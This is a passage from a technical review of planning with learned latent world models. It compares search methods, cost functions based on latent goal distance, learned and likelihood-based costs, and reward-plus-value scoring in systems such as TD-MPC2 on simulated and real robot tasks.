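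Holding one decision per block can also hurt. Yin and colleagues tried it with NG, a planner that executes the candidate with the lowest predicted cost instead of an average of the elites. Successes in 96 episodes rose from 35 to 54 on Wall and from 75 to 90 on PointMaze, but fell from 52 to 34 on Push-T. In 24 of the Push-T episodes that they examined more closely, 35.4% of the planned five-action movements were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for CEM with held decisions. NG's plans had a median predicted cost of 0.132, but the states they reached had a median cost of 0.535. Five equal actions add up to a large movement, so a planner that picks one extreme sample can easily leave the region where the model is accurate. Averaging the elites makes this less likely.

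Holding decisions raised success in 10 of 13 further combinations of model, planner and task, and lowered it in two, though neither loss was significant. Most of these changes were small. The clearest gain was in a U-shaped maze, where 10 of CEM's 13 failures disappeared.

### Checking individual failures

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, diagnose failures one at a time. They use tasks with a known solution and compute the solution's predicted cost with the model. If this cost is lower than that of every candidate they recorded from CEM, the search missed a plan that scores better than any of them. Otherwise the scoring is at fault, because the model gives at least one failing candidate a cost no higher than the solution's.

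On the standard Push-T episodes, the search missed a solution that the model scored as better than the sequence it chose in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with a JEPA-WMs model. The same happened in 19 of 25 failures on Wall. Adding 100 action sequences from similar demonstrations to the final candidates raised Push-T successes from 62 to 78 out of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 82 with the JEPA-WMs model, and both models scored the candidates the same way as before.

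These shares are much higher than the 34% that Yin and colleagues found on Push-T. The results are compatible because the 34% is only what one planner avoided, while Jia and colleagues show that a lower-cost plan existed. Neither result guarantees that a planner could find that plan within 9,000 rollouts.

On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution by contrast never had a lower cost than CEM's candidates. The cost ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time on real outcomes, but only 54% of the time on predicted outcomes, barely better than chance. Making the search four times as large clearly lowered the real cost for DINO-WM on tasks where search caused the failures, but not where scoring did. Even on Push-T, half of DINO-WM's failures became scoring failures when the distance to the goal was doubled. The finding that search causes most failures therefore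 applies to short tasks on which the model is accurate.

### What replanning repairs

Replanning gives a planner another chance to find a good action sequence. On Wall and PointMaze, DINO-WM and DDP-WM with the released planner had failed in 179 of 600 episodes after one plan but in only 33 after three. With rate-matched CEM, they had failed in 110 after one plan and 19 after two, fewer than with the released planner after three. Replanning changed little on Push-T, where DDP-WM's failures fell only from 23 to 19 out of 150 episodes over the three plans.

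Replanning does not help if the planner makes the same mistake every time. In *Stuck in Place*, Lee, Lee and Choi (2026) studied a gradient planner with a warm start on block-pushing tasks. In the four settings they examined most closely, at least 97% of failures were stalls, in which the block stayed still while the model predicted progress. In most stalls, the agent moved slightly out and back. The planner then started again from the same state and the same plan, and gradient descent returned almost the same actions. Two consecutive chunks of actions typically differed by 7% to 8%.

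Starting each plan from random actions breaks the loop, and it raised success from 53% to 66% with a T-shaped block and from 26% to 45% with an I-shaped block that was not in the training data. In a maze, however, random starts lowered success from 79% to 71%. Another remedy stores the difference between each prediction and the real outcome and adds that difference to later predictions for similar states and actions, so the model no longer predicts progress from a movement that has just failed. With this remedy, success was 69% with the T-shaped block and 31% with the I-shaped block.

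Changing the search does not remove the underlying error. With CEM the agent kept moving, but the block stayed in place in at least 90% of failures in three of the settings. Lee and colleagues also examined 101 stalls of the gradient planner. They found no case where it had missed a simple plan that scored better under the model than staying still and would actually have lowered the cost. After they trained the model further on the planner's own attempts, success with the T-shaped block rose to 76% with random starts and 79% with stored errors.

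### Making gradient planning reliable

Agrawal and colleagues compared the predicted and real distances to the goal while a planner improved its plan. In a maze, gradient descent steadily lowered the predicted distance but not the real one. With CEM, both distances fell together. The researchers considered two explanations for the failure of gradient descent. It might lead the model into states absent from its training data, or the cost might vary so unevenly with the actions that the planner stops in a poor local minimum.

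To test the first explanation, researchers ran the gradient planner's plans in a simulator and trained the model on the true results. Success rose from 68% to 88% in the maze but did not change on Push-T or Wall, so more data from the planner's own states was not enough.

Their other method, adversarial training, smooths the predictor. For each recorded step, it finds small changes $\delta_z$ to the latent state and $\delta_a$ to the action that increase the prediction error as much as possible, and then trains the predictor to give the recorded outcome anyway:

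$$\min_P\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\lVert P(E(o_t)+\delta_z,\,a_t+\delta_a)-E(o_{t+1})\rVert^2\Big].$$

The method approximates the worst changes with one gradient calculation, so it needs no simulator and only about twice as many backward passes as ordinary training. The table gives success rates over 50 episodes per task.

| Task | Gradient descent, original model | Gradient descent, adversarially trained model | CEM, original model |
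|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 42% | 76% | 66% |

Gradient descent matched or beat CEM on all four tasks in about a tenth of the time. The CEM results come from the original model, though, so it is unclear whether CEM would also improve with adversarial training. Adversarial training helped LeWorldModel less, raising gradient planning from 72% to 82% on Push-T and from 74% to 80% on Wall.

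Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, change the search and leave the model alone. Their planner, GRASP, does not begin with a rollout. It guesses all the intermediate latent states $z_1,\dots,z_{H-1}$ as well as the actions, with $z_0$ fixed at the start and $z_H$ at the goal, and tries to make each state follow from the one before:

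$$\min_{z,\,a}\;\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\lVert P(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2.$$

The predictor can evaluate all the steps at once, and gradients don't have to pass through a long chain of predictions. However, the planner can exploit the predictor's errors. Psenka and colleagues found that a tiny change to a latent state could make the predictor output the goal from almost anywhere. GRASP therefore ignores the gradient with respect to the predictor's input state and adds a term that pulls every one-step prediction towards the goal. It also adds random noise to the guessed states to help them escape from impossible routes, such as a straight line through a wall. Every 100 steps, it runs ordinary gradient descent on a full rollout to bring the plan back in line with the model. Without these corrections, success on Push-T with a 40-action horizon fell from 59% to 1.6%.

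The planners did not replan. The table gives success on Push-T over 500 trials and the median planning time of the successful trials.

| Horizon in actions | CEM | Plain gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4%, 35 s | 51.0%, 18 s | 59.0%, 9 s |
| 50 | 30.2%, 96 s | 37.6%, 76 s | 43.4%, 15 s |
| 60 | 7.2%, 83 s | 16.4%, 147 s | 26.2%, 49 s |
| 80 | 2.8%, 132 s | 6.4%, 161 s | 10.4%, 59 s |

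GRASP is faster than CEM at every plan length and succeeds more often at 50 actions or more, but at 80 actions it fails in nine out of ten trials. At 30 actions or fewer, CEM succeeds at least as often as GRASP on all three tasks. Psenka and colleagues measured success under the learned world model, so the real success rates could be lower.

A planner can also combine gradients with sampling. The planner in *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) takes several gradient steps on every candidate in each CEM round before choosing the elites. This keeps many starting points and improves each one, but it requires a backward pass for every candidate.

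Another option is to train the encoder so that recorded movements trace straighter paths through latent space. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) reports that this makes latent distance a better guide to the length of the real route and consistently improved results on two-dimensional goal-reaching tasks. It does not prevent stalls, however, since the main models in which Lee and colleagues found them had all been trained this way.

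## Scoring an imagined future by its distance to the goal

With the latent goal distance as the cost, a person can set a new task by photographing the result they want. LeWorldModel uses the squared distance,

$$C=\lVert \hat z_H-E(o_g)\rVert^2,$$

while V-JEPA 2-AC uses absolute differences instead of squares. Comparing raw pixels would be just as convenient, but large objects such as the robot's own arm would dominate the result.

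The cost assumes that states close together in latent space are also easy to reach from each other, but training with a prediction loss does not enforce this. In the ball-and-door example, an encoder that gives similar images similar latent states will tend to put the state with the ball at the wall closer to the goal state than the one with the ball in the doorway, even though the ball needs 31 actions to reach the goal from the wall and only 16 from the doorway.

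### Why the distance misleads

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) mapped LeWorldModel's cost in a two-room environment by drawing the agent at every permitted position on a grid. For one goal, the rank correlation between the cost and the length of the shortest route to the goal was 0.91 among positions within 12 pixels by that route, but -0.17 over all positions. The maps had patches of low cost far from the goal, and in every failed episode the agent got stuck in one small region.

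The researchers think the latent states lie near a curved surface. Two states can then be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, like towns at opposite ends of a rolled-up map. States that are close along the surface are also close in a straight line, which would explain why the cost works near the goal. Methods that reconstruct a layout from each latent state's nearest neighbours recovered the floor plan of the two rooms, while methods that rely on straight-line distances between all latent states folded it over itself.

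Li and colleagues, whose time-based cost reached about 97% in the introduction's two-room comparison, offer another explanation. A linear formula recovers the agent's position almost perfectly from LeWorldModel's latent state, but the directions that carry the position account for only 0.5% to 0.7% of the squared distance to the goal. If the squared distance is 1,000 and position accounts for 6 of it, halving the agent's distance to the goal lowers the total by 4.5, and a 0.5% rise in the other directions' share cancels the gain. On far goals, the planner succeeded in 90.8% of trials when it used only the position directions, but in 1.7% when it used either the full distance or only the other directions. A larger search with the full distance reached 2.5%.

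A final-state cost can also mislead because it scores only the end of a plan. If plans cover 25 actions and the goal is 5 actions away, one that wanders and arrives at the last step scores as well as one that goes straight there and waits. Vesessook and Yang note in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that a planner that replans before finishing its plan never reaches the step it scored. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part instead repaired planning on Push-T and in the two-room environment. Goals that are too far away cause the opposite problem. According to *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, a model can guide planning only if the target is close to the end of the imagined trajectory.

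### The two-room study

Singh found that a rebuilt LeWorldModel reached 94% of goals 25 frames ahead and 26% of goals 100 frames ahead. In a follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, he tested whether inaccurate predictions caused the drop. He ran the model forward with recorded actions and measured its error as a percentage of the error from assuming that nothing moves. The result was 7% after 5 environment steps, 9% after 25, 15% after 50 and 19% after 75. The recordings were too short to test 100 steps. During planning the model predicts only 25 steps ahead, so its predictions were accurate over three times the range that the planner used.

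The cost was much worse. Singh encoded images of recorded positions and compared 7,140 pairs:

| True distance | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The cost hardly changes with distance beyond about 80 units and falls slightly beyond 120, so moving away from the goal can lower the cost. The failures fit this pattern. The planner reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

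Singh then replaced the cost function and left the encoder, predictor and search unchanged. One replacement recovers the agent's position from each latent state with a linear formula and measures the distance between positions. The other is a small network that estimates how many frames separate two states. It is trained on pairs of frames from the same recording and never receives the agent's position.

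| Cost | Correlation with straight-line distance | Cost across the wall relative to the same room | Far goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.43 | 0.96 | 26% |
| Distance between recovered positions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Estimated number of frames | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% |

The network measures straight-line distance less accurately than the linear formula. But for pairs of states with the same straight-line separation, its estimates are 24% higher when the wall lies between them (third column). This helps a planner because the detour through the door takes time. With a third of the action budget, the planner also reached 92% of the far goals using the network, compared with 20% using the latent distance.

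The ranking was different with the original LeWorldModel weights. Planning reached 70% of far goals with the linear formula, 34% with the network and 14% with the latent distance. The network was trained on encoded images, but during planning it scores predicted latent states, which can differ from anything in its training data. Switching from real to predicted states raised the network's error by 3% on Singh's own model and by 74% on the original weights, whose predictor is less accurate.

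A learned cost therefore needs predicted states in its training data, but including them is not enough. The network that reached 34% had trained on both kinds of state, which cut the rise in error from 74% to 11%, and it still did far worse than a linear formula.

Singh also compared four trained models and found that the better latent distance ranked pairs by true distance, the more far goals the planner reached:

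| Model | One-step prediction error | Rank correlation of latent and true distance | Far goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | 0.829 | 0.87 | 80% |
| Run 0 | – | 0.85 | 66% |
| Singh's main model | 0.116 | 0.45 | 26% |
| Original weights | 0.410 | 0.42 | 14% |

He adds that success fell as prediction accuracy rose, but the table does not fully support this, because the original weights predict less accurately than his main model and also plan worse. The two better planners differ from the others in several training settings at once, so the comparison cannot show which setting matters.

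The study uses only one environment and one training seed per model, with 50 episodes per test. Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, estimate the standard deviation of a single 50-episode evaluation at about 6 percentage points. Chance could easily explain the rise from 94% to 98% that Singh measured on near goals, but the rise from 26% to 98% is far too large to be chance.

### Measuring distance along the route

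Li and colleagues tested their time-based cost with three seeds and on a second world model. With PLDM, success in the two-room environment rose from 32.7% to 84.0%. When they shuffled the time labels, success fell to zero with both models, so the extra network did not cause the gain.

The training pairs have to span long stretches of time. With the same number of pairs, the planner reached 97.5% of far goals when the gaps within pairs could be as long as a whole recording, and 36.7% when they were at most 50 frames. The recordings also need to include the doorway. In a separate test, the success rate was 100% when the recordings covered the doorway well and 0% when they rarely included it.

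The time between two frames is only a rough label for the distance between them. An agent that wanders takes longer than it needs to. Li and colleagues also put the two states of each pair in random order, so the label does not reflect that knocking over a tower is quicker than building it. In their two-room recordings, however, the label had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the length of the shortest route.

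You and colleagues avoid training a cost altogether. They encode a random sample of training images and link two latent states if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. Each link is short enough for straight-line distance to be reliable, and the length of the shortest chain of links approximates the distance along the curved surface. If $q$ is the predicted final state, $g$ the goal and $D_{ij}$ the length of the shortest chain between samples $v_i$ and $v_j$, the cost is

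$$C(q,g)=\min_{i,j}\big[\lVert q-v_i\rVert+D_{ij}+\lVert v_j-g\rVert\big],$$

where $i$ ranges over the four samples nearest to $q$ and $j$ over the four nearest to $g$. When $q$ and $g$ are close neighbours, the planner uses their straight-line distance. Since the chains are computed in advance, a search takes at most 7% longer.

You et al. also ran the planner with a perfect predictor, a simulator that carried out every candidate plan, to separate the effects of a bad cost function from those of bad predictions. Each row of the table gives success rates on 100 start-goal pairs.

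| Task and goal distance in actions | Latent distance, learned predictor | Graph distance, learned predictor | Latent distance, perfect predictor | Graph distance, perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, 75 | 24% | 94% | 19% | 100% |
| Moving a cube, 100 | 31% | 50% | 38% | 74% |
| Push-T, 25 | 90% | 88% | 94% | 95% |
| Push-T, 100 | 14% | 28% | 13% | 36% |

In the two-room environment, planning with the latent distance did no better when the predictions were perfect, which is strong evidence that the cost function was at fault. On the cube task, both the predictions and the cost function were at fault, since fixing either one alone left many failures. For near goals on Push-T, the choice of cost function made almost no difference.

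Searching more candidates did not make up for a bad cost function. Quadrupling the number of candidates improved results with the latent distance by at most 3.2 percentage points on the farthest goals of any task. This fits Jia and colleagues' finding that scoring causes a larger share of failures when the goal is farther away.

Even with a perfect predictor and the graph, the planner failed on 64% of the far Push-T goals. You et al. suspect that contact is the cause. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, so the two states may be neighbours in the graph even though the robot can lift the cube in only one of them. The starts and goals also came from recordings used to train the world model, so it is unclear how well the graph would work in unfamiliar surroundings.

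### Learning the cost from easy starts first

The latent distance works near the goal, so Mylonas and Spyropoulos first have their planner solve easy cases with the ordinary cost. They then train a correction on those attempts, move the starting positions farther out, and repeat.

The correction is a small adapter network that changes the predicted and goal latent states before the planner compares them. At first it changes nothing, so the first attempts use the plain latent distance. The predictor still receives the original latent states.

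Successful attempts supply most of the training pairs. If an attempt reached the goal, a later image should usually have a lower cost than an earlier one. Let $c_{\text{early}}$ and $c_{\text{late}}$ be the adapted costs of the two images and $m$ a margin. The loss for the pair is

$$\max\{0,\;m+c_{\text{late}}-c_{\text{early}}\},$$

which is zero once the later image's cost is lower by at least the margin. Some successful attempts go in circles, so Mylonas and Spyropoulos first cut out any loop in which the ball returns to a place it had already visited.

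Failed attempts also supply pairs, because some got part of the way to the goal. For each of up to five images from a failed attempt, the method finds the closest image on every successful route to the same goal and averages the three smallest distances. It treats images with lower averages as nearer to the goal. This step depends on the current adapter, so the adapter's mistakes can feed back into training.

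In the two-room environment, the starting area grew in eight stages around 12 training goals, and the planner made 6,121 attempts. Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested the result on 50 cases with new goals, using the same starts and search settings for both costs. Success rose from 54% to 98%. When the wall blocked the straight line to the goal, it rose from 4 of 23 cases to 22 of 23, and the planner still solved every case it had solved before. In a U-shaped maze, success rose from 82% to 96%. All of that gain came from goals that required a detour, where successes rose from 16 to 23 out of 25. The maze result is less certain because the gain is seven cases out of 50.

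They also moved the wall and the door without retraining the adapter. In pairs of positions across the wall from the goal, the position with the shorter route had the smaller plain latent distance 48.5% of the time, which is about chance, and the lower adapted cost 77.1% of the time. They did not run the planner in these new layouts.

The method needs no map and no labels for progress, but someone must be able to tell when an attempt has succeeded and start the agent close to the goal. Covering the starting positions is easy for a ball with two coordinates, but the number of positions would grow very quickly for a robot arm and several objects.

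### Using the training loss as the cost

*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* takes the cost from the training loss of its predictor, S-JEPA. In training, S-JEPA receives the current latent state, a sequence of actions and the real future latent state mixed with random noise, and learns to output the clean future state. It can copy most of the answer from its input when there is little noise, but has to predict it from the actions when there is a lot.

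To score a candidate, the planner puts the goal in place of the real future. Let $g$ be the goal's latent state, $g_\tau$ the same state with noise of level $\tau$, $z$ the current latent state, $a$ the candidate and $f$ the predictor. The cost is the predictor's average error in recovering the goal, with a weight $\lambda_\tau$ for each noise level:

$$E(a)=\sum_\tau \lambda_\tau\;\mathbb E\,\lVert f(g_\tau,\tau,z,a)-g\rVert^2.$$

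If the actions can lead to the goal, the predictor recovers it well and the cost is low. If they can't, its output shifts towards a future the actions do allow. The predictor covers the whole action sequence in one pass at each noise level, without a rollout.

If this sum includes every noise level with suitable weights, half of it plus a constant is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the goal's probability given the actions. A low cost then guarantees that the goal has at least a certain probability under the model. To save time, the planner uses only two noise levels and one random draw for each, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly. Its ranking of candidates correlated at 0.97 with that of a version using 16 levels and four draws.

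At the highest noise level, the noised goal contains no information about the goal. The best the predictor can do is output the average of all the futures that the actions allow, and the cost becomes

$$\lVert \text{average future}-g\rVert^2,$$

which is the ordinary latent goal distance. The latent distance is therefore one extreme of the new cost.

The two costs differ when an action can have more than one result. Suppose the goal is at 2 on a line. Action A takes the ball to 2 or -2 with equal probability, and action B always takes it to 1. The average result of A is 0, so its squared distance to the goal is 4, while B's is 1. A planner using the latent distance would therefore choose B, which never reaches the goal. With little noise, the noised goal might be at 1.9. For A, the predictor outputs a value close to 2, the possible future nearest to 1.9, and the error is almost zero. For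 B, it outputs 1, and the error is 1. A planner using the new cost would therefore choose A, which reaches the goal half the time.

A variant of the two-room environment tests this case. The wall has two doors that look the same, but only one is open, and the goal lies just behind the wall between them. Over 50 trials, S-JEPA succeeded in 86% with the new cost and 42% with its high-noise limit, and DINO-WM succeeded in 38%. The new cost's advantage over its high-noise limit shrank as the open door became more predictable, from 44 percentage points when each door was equally likely to be open, to 12 points when one of them was open 90% of the time, and to zero when the same door was always open.

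The new cost would not free the ball in the original example, because that ball always moves as intended and each candidate therefore has a single result. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* proves that when the future is a single normal distribution with a fixed spread, the new cost ranks candidates in the same order as the latent distance does, whatever the noise level.

The training horizon also limits how far ahead the cost is useful. On recordings of a simulated arm, S-JEPA compared the recorded action with a grid of 441 alternatives. After training on futures up to 0.5 seconds ahead, 0.4% of the alternatives scored better than the recorded action when the goal was 0.5 seconds away, but 53% did when the goal was 2 seconds away, which is no better than chance. Training on futures up to 2 seconds ahead reduced the 53% to 1.7%. The latent distance improved almost as much, to 3.1%, so most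 of this benefit comes from the training horizon, not the new cost.

CALVIN is a simulated tabletop where a robot arm moves blocks, opens a drawer and switches lights. The results table gives success rates on 1,011 tasks. The latent-distance planner uses an ordinary predictor with the same architecture, data and amount of training.

| Training horizon | Latent distance, goal image | Likelihood cost, goal image | Likelihood cost, written instruction |
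|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 27% | 46% | 52% |
| 2 seconds | 31% | 57% | 63% |

Given a written instruction, S-JEPA generates a latent state that would satisfy it and uses that state as the goal. In the paper's headline comparison, S-JEPA scores 63% with an instruction, while the other method scores 31% with a goal image. When both use goal images at the same horizon, the scores are 57% and 31%.

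At the shorter horizon, S-JEPA reached 32% when it used only the high-noise limit, so the new predictor accounts for 5 of the 19 percentage points gained and the cost for the other 14. Most of those 14 came from tasks where the model's sampled futures differed widely, which is consistent with the theory. Grasping was still hard. With the likelihood cost, the planner completed 28% of the tasks that involved a grasp and 69% of the others.

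On a real robot arm, S-JEPA completed 85 of 100 trials from a goal image, compared with 60 for the latent distance. With typed instructions, S-JEPA completed 94. The trials covered five tasks, from reaching to picking up an object, and a plan took 1.2 seconds. Both predictors had also trained on 200 recordings from that arm, so the results provide little evidence about performance on arms the model has never seen. In tests with four instructions in a row, the arm finished 11 of 15 sequences.

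On the standard Push-T, maze and two-room tasks, where actions have predictable results, S-JEPA was faster than DINO-WM but not more successful. It solved all 50 maze problems in 9 minutes, while DINO-WM took 145 minutes.

### Checking whether the cost ranks candidates correctly

The candidate-ranking test described earlier can also compare cost functions before anyone runs full trials. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compute the rank correlation between the latent cost and the real distance to the goal for 64 random candidates from each of 30 starts. A second measure computes the same correlation at the beginning, middle and end of a CEM search.

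They also work out when the ranking is certain to be right. Suppose the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$, and the predicted final state is off by at most $\epsilon$. A candidate at real distance $c_i$ then has a latent distance of at most $s_{\max}c_i+\epsilon$, and a worse one at $c_j$ has at least $s_{\min}c_j-\epsilon$. The planner is sure to prefer the better one if

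$$s_{\min}\,c_j>s_{\max}\,c_i+2\epsilon.$$

With factors between 1 and 2 and an error of 0.5, a candidate 1 unit from the goal is guaranteed to rank above only those more than 3 units away. As CEM narrows its search, the candidates become more alike, so the guarantee covers fewer pairs.

Measurements on Push-T show the same effect. LeWorldModel's rank correlation was 0.40 for the first candidates, 0.23 halfway through the search and 0.04 among the final elites. Wang and colleagues added an inverse-dynamics loss and a second loss for predicting the recorded action from the current and goal latent states. This raised the correlation for the first candidates to 0.54, but the correlation among the final elites was still about zero. The cost can guide the search to a good region without identifying the best plan there. *D-JEPA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses these close comparisons by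 training a model on the results of carrying out competing candidates.

Rank correlation explains only part of the difference in success. After one pass through the training data, the results on Push-T were as follows:

| Training losses | Rank correlation, random candidates | Success |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.28 | 49% |
| With inverse dynamics | 0.42 | 64% |
| With both added losses | 0.41 | 93% |

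The second loss raised success by 29 points without improving the correlation. The gains were largest early in training. After ten passes, the model with both losses reached 98.7% success, compared with a published 96% for LeWorldModel. Wang and colleagues trained each version only once.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap on Push-T. A learned cost ranked candidates much better, but success rose only from 40% to 53% for goals 50 actions away and from 16% to 22% for goals 75 actions away. Pushing a block also depends on accurate predictions of contact and on recovering from mistakes.

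### Training the encoder so that plain distance works

Researchers can also keep the latent distance and change the latent space. Some hierarchical planners measure the distance in an upper level's latent space, and others replace it with a learned reward or value function. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* keeps a single level and adds a loss that discourages bends in recorded trajectories. With $v_t=z_{t+1}-z_t$ for the movement between two latent states, the loss is

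$$\mathcal L_{\text{curv}}=1-\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}.$$

A path is straight when its successive movements all point the same way. A path that goes 3 units east and then 4 units north is 7 units long, but its ends are only 5 units apart. If the encoder straightens this path without changing its length, its ends will be 7 units apart.

The table gives success rates for a gradient planner that replans at every step. All three versions start from the DINOv2 encoder, and the last two add a trainable layer.

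| Task | DINOv2 alone | With trained layer | With trained layer and straightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 77% | 91% | 100% |
| U-shaped maze | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Larger maze | 77% | 97% | 99% |
| Push-T | 66% | 79% | 85% |

Much of the gain in the larger maze and on Push-T comes from training a layer, even without straightening. For goals 50 actions away, straightening raised success in the larger maze from 72% to 88%. On Push-T, success went from 27% to 24%, a change well within the noise.

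Straight trajectories do not guarantee good plans. In tests by Liu and colleagues, who trained latent states to encode positions and velocities, LeWorldModel had the straightest trajectories on the cube task but planned less successfully. The loss they added made trajectories less straight but raised the success rate. The distance between two latent states is also the same in both directions, so even with straight trajectories it cannot show that a step is easy to take but hard to undo.

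In manipulation, precision near the goal can matter more than the route. In a cube-stacking task, a trial succeeds only if the robot's hand ends within 2 cm of its goal position. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, used a linear formula to estimate the hand's position from latent states. The typical error was 3.2 cm for LeWorldModel and between 2.1 and 4.0 cm for three pretrained encoders, all above the 2 cm tolerance.

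Their remedy is an extra training loss for recovering whatever quantities decide success, such as the positions of the hand and the block, from both encoded and predicted latent states. They discard the extra part after training, so planning works as before and needs no additional sensors.

The hand error fell to 0.14 cm in a model trained on the hand's position, but success rose much less. Over 2,000 paired trials per task, training on all the quantities in the success criterion raised success by 3.5 percentage points on Push-T, 3.4 on the cube task and 5 on stacking, where the original rate was 30%. It made no significant difference on a task of inserting a coffee pod. With one pretrained encoder, the latent states became more precise but the success rate fell. Hara and Suzuki tested only goals that a recording had reached within 25 steps, and they exclude mazes and walls, where the difficulty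 is finding a route.

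## Scoring with rewards, value estimates and fixed constraints

A goal image suits tasks that end in a state someone can photograph, but not tasks like running as fast as possible, where every step matters. For such tasks, engineers define a reward, a number that the agent receives after each action, and the planner searches for the actions with the highest total reward. The agent observes real rewards only for actions it carries out, so the planner also needs a model that predicts the reward of each imagined step.

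### Rewards within the horizon and value beyond it

A planner with a horizon of $H$ steps can add up $H$ predicted rewards. To account for everything after that, it adds a value, a learned estimate of the rewards that follow the last imagined state:

$$S=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,\hat r_k+\gamma^H\,Q(\hat z_H,a_H).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. $Q(z,a)$ estimates the discounted total reward if the agent takes action $a$ in latent state $z$ and then follows its policy. Maximising $S$ is the same as minimising a cost of $-S$, so the value term corresponds to the terminal cost in classical MPC.

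Suppose a robot earns one point for each part it sorts, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the horizon is three steps. In plan A, the robot sorts three parts from a nearly empty bin, and the expected rewards after that are worth 2. In plan B, it spends the three steps moving to a full bin, and the expected rewards after that are worth 10.

| Plan | Rewards within the horizon | Discounted value at the end | Total |
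|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 | 0.729 × 2 = 1.46 | 4.17 |
| B | 0 | 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 | 7.29 |

The planner picks A when it scores plans by rewards alone, but switches to B when it adds the value estimate. If $Q$ is 5 instead of 10 for the full bin, B's total drops to 3.65 and the robot stays where it is. The robot also stays if $Q$ is too high for the nearly empty bin, at 7, because A's total then rises to 7.81.

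If the predicted rewards and states are exact and $Q$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$, each plan's estimated total is off by at most $\gamma^H\varepsilon$. The planner can then choose the worse of two plans only if their true totals differ by no more than $2\gamma^H\varepsilon$. A longer horizon shrinks this margin slowly. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the factor $\gamma^H$ is 0.97 after three steps and 0.61 after fifty, and a fifty-step rollout adds far more prediction error.

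### TD-MPC2

The standard design of this kind is *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), which trains five networks: an encoder, a predictor, a reward model, a value model and a policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still ranks the system among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

The encoder, predictor, reward model and value model share one loss, which adds up the errors in predicting the next latent state, the reward and the value over a short rollout. The loss does not require the model to reconstruct images. When rewards vary, the reward term helps prevent collapse, because a constant latent state cannot predict them.

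The value model learns by temporal-difference learning, the "TD" in the name. Its training target for a recorded step is

$$q=r+\gamma\,\bar Q\big(z',p(z')\big),$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward, $z'$ the next latent state, $p$ the policy and $\bar Q$ a slowly updated copy of the value model. With a reward of 1, a $\gamma$ of 0.9 and an estimate of 5 for the next state, the target is 5.5. If the right estimate was 3, the target should have been 3.7, so the mistake passes to the earlier state. The policy makes this worse because it learns to choose actions with a high $Q$, including those whose $Q$ is too high. To limit the effect, Hansen and colleagues train five value models and use the lower estimate of two picked at random.

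At each decision, the system plans with MPPI, using a warm start and drawing some candidates from the policy and the rest at random. The policy's candidates speed up the search, but the policy alone does not determine the plan.

Hansen and colleagues tested the system on 104 simulated tasks, from making a dog run to picking up household objects, using the same settings for every task. It learned faster and scored higher than earlier methods in all four task collections. In most tasks, the system received measurements such as joint positions instead of images. On ten tasks with images, it performed about as well as the two best alternatives.

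Hansen and colleagues also trained single agents on 80 tasks at once, using 545 million recorded steps. The average score out of 100 rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 49.5 with 5 million, 68.0 with 48 million and 70.6 with 317 million. They see no sign that the score is reaching a limit, but the last increase in parameters, more than sixfold, added only 2.6 points.

Adapting to a new task takes more work when plans are scored with rewards than when they are scored against a goal image. Hansen and colleagues trained an agent on 70 tasks and then let it practise ten new ones for 20,000 steps each. It scored about twice as high as an agent trained from scratch, but it still needed a reward and practice for every new task. They mention that the distance to a goal in a latent space could serve as a reward, though this would bring back the problems with using that distance.

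### A value learned for the wrong behaviour

The training target above uses the policy's action, $p(z')$, but the planner chooses the agent's actions. $Q$ therefore estimates the return after the horizon as if the policy, rather than the planner, were choosing the actions.

This can mislead the planner even if $Q$ has no error. Suppose the policy would earn only 5 at the full bin, while the planner would earn 10. A perfect estimate for the policy is 5, so the planner never leaves the nearly empty bin.

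*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025), or BMPC, measures the gap between planner and policy by comparing the value of the planner's final action sequence with the average value of the sequences the policy proposed. On locomotion tasks with many joints, much of TD-MPC2's performance came from planning at the time of use, and its policy alone was weaker. BMPC trains the policy to imitate the planner, much as LeCun proposed for his agent, so that the value model learns about behaviour closer to what the agent will do.

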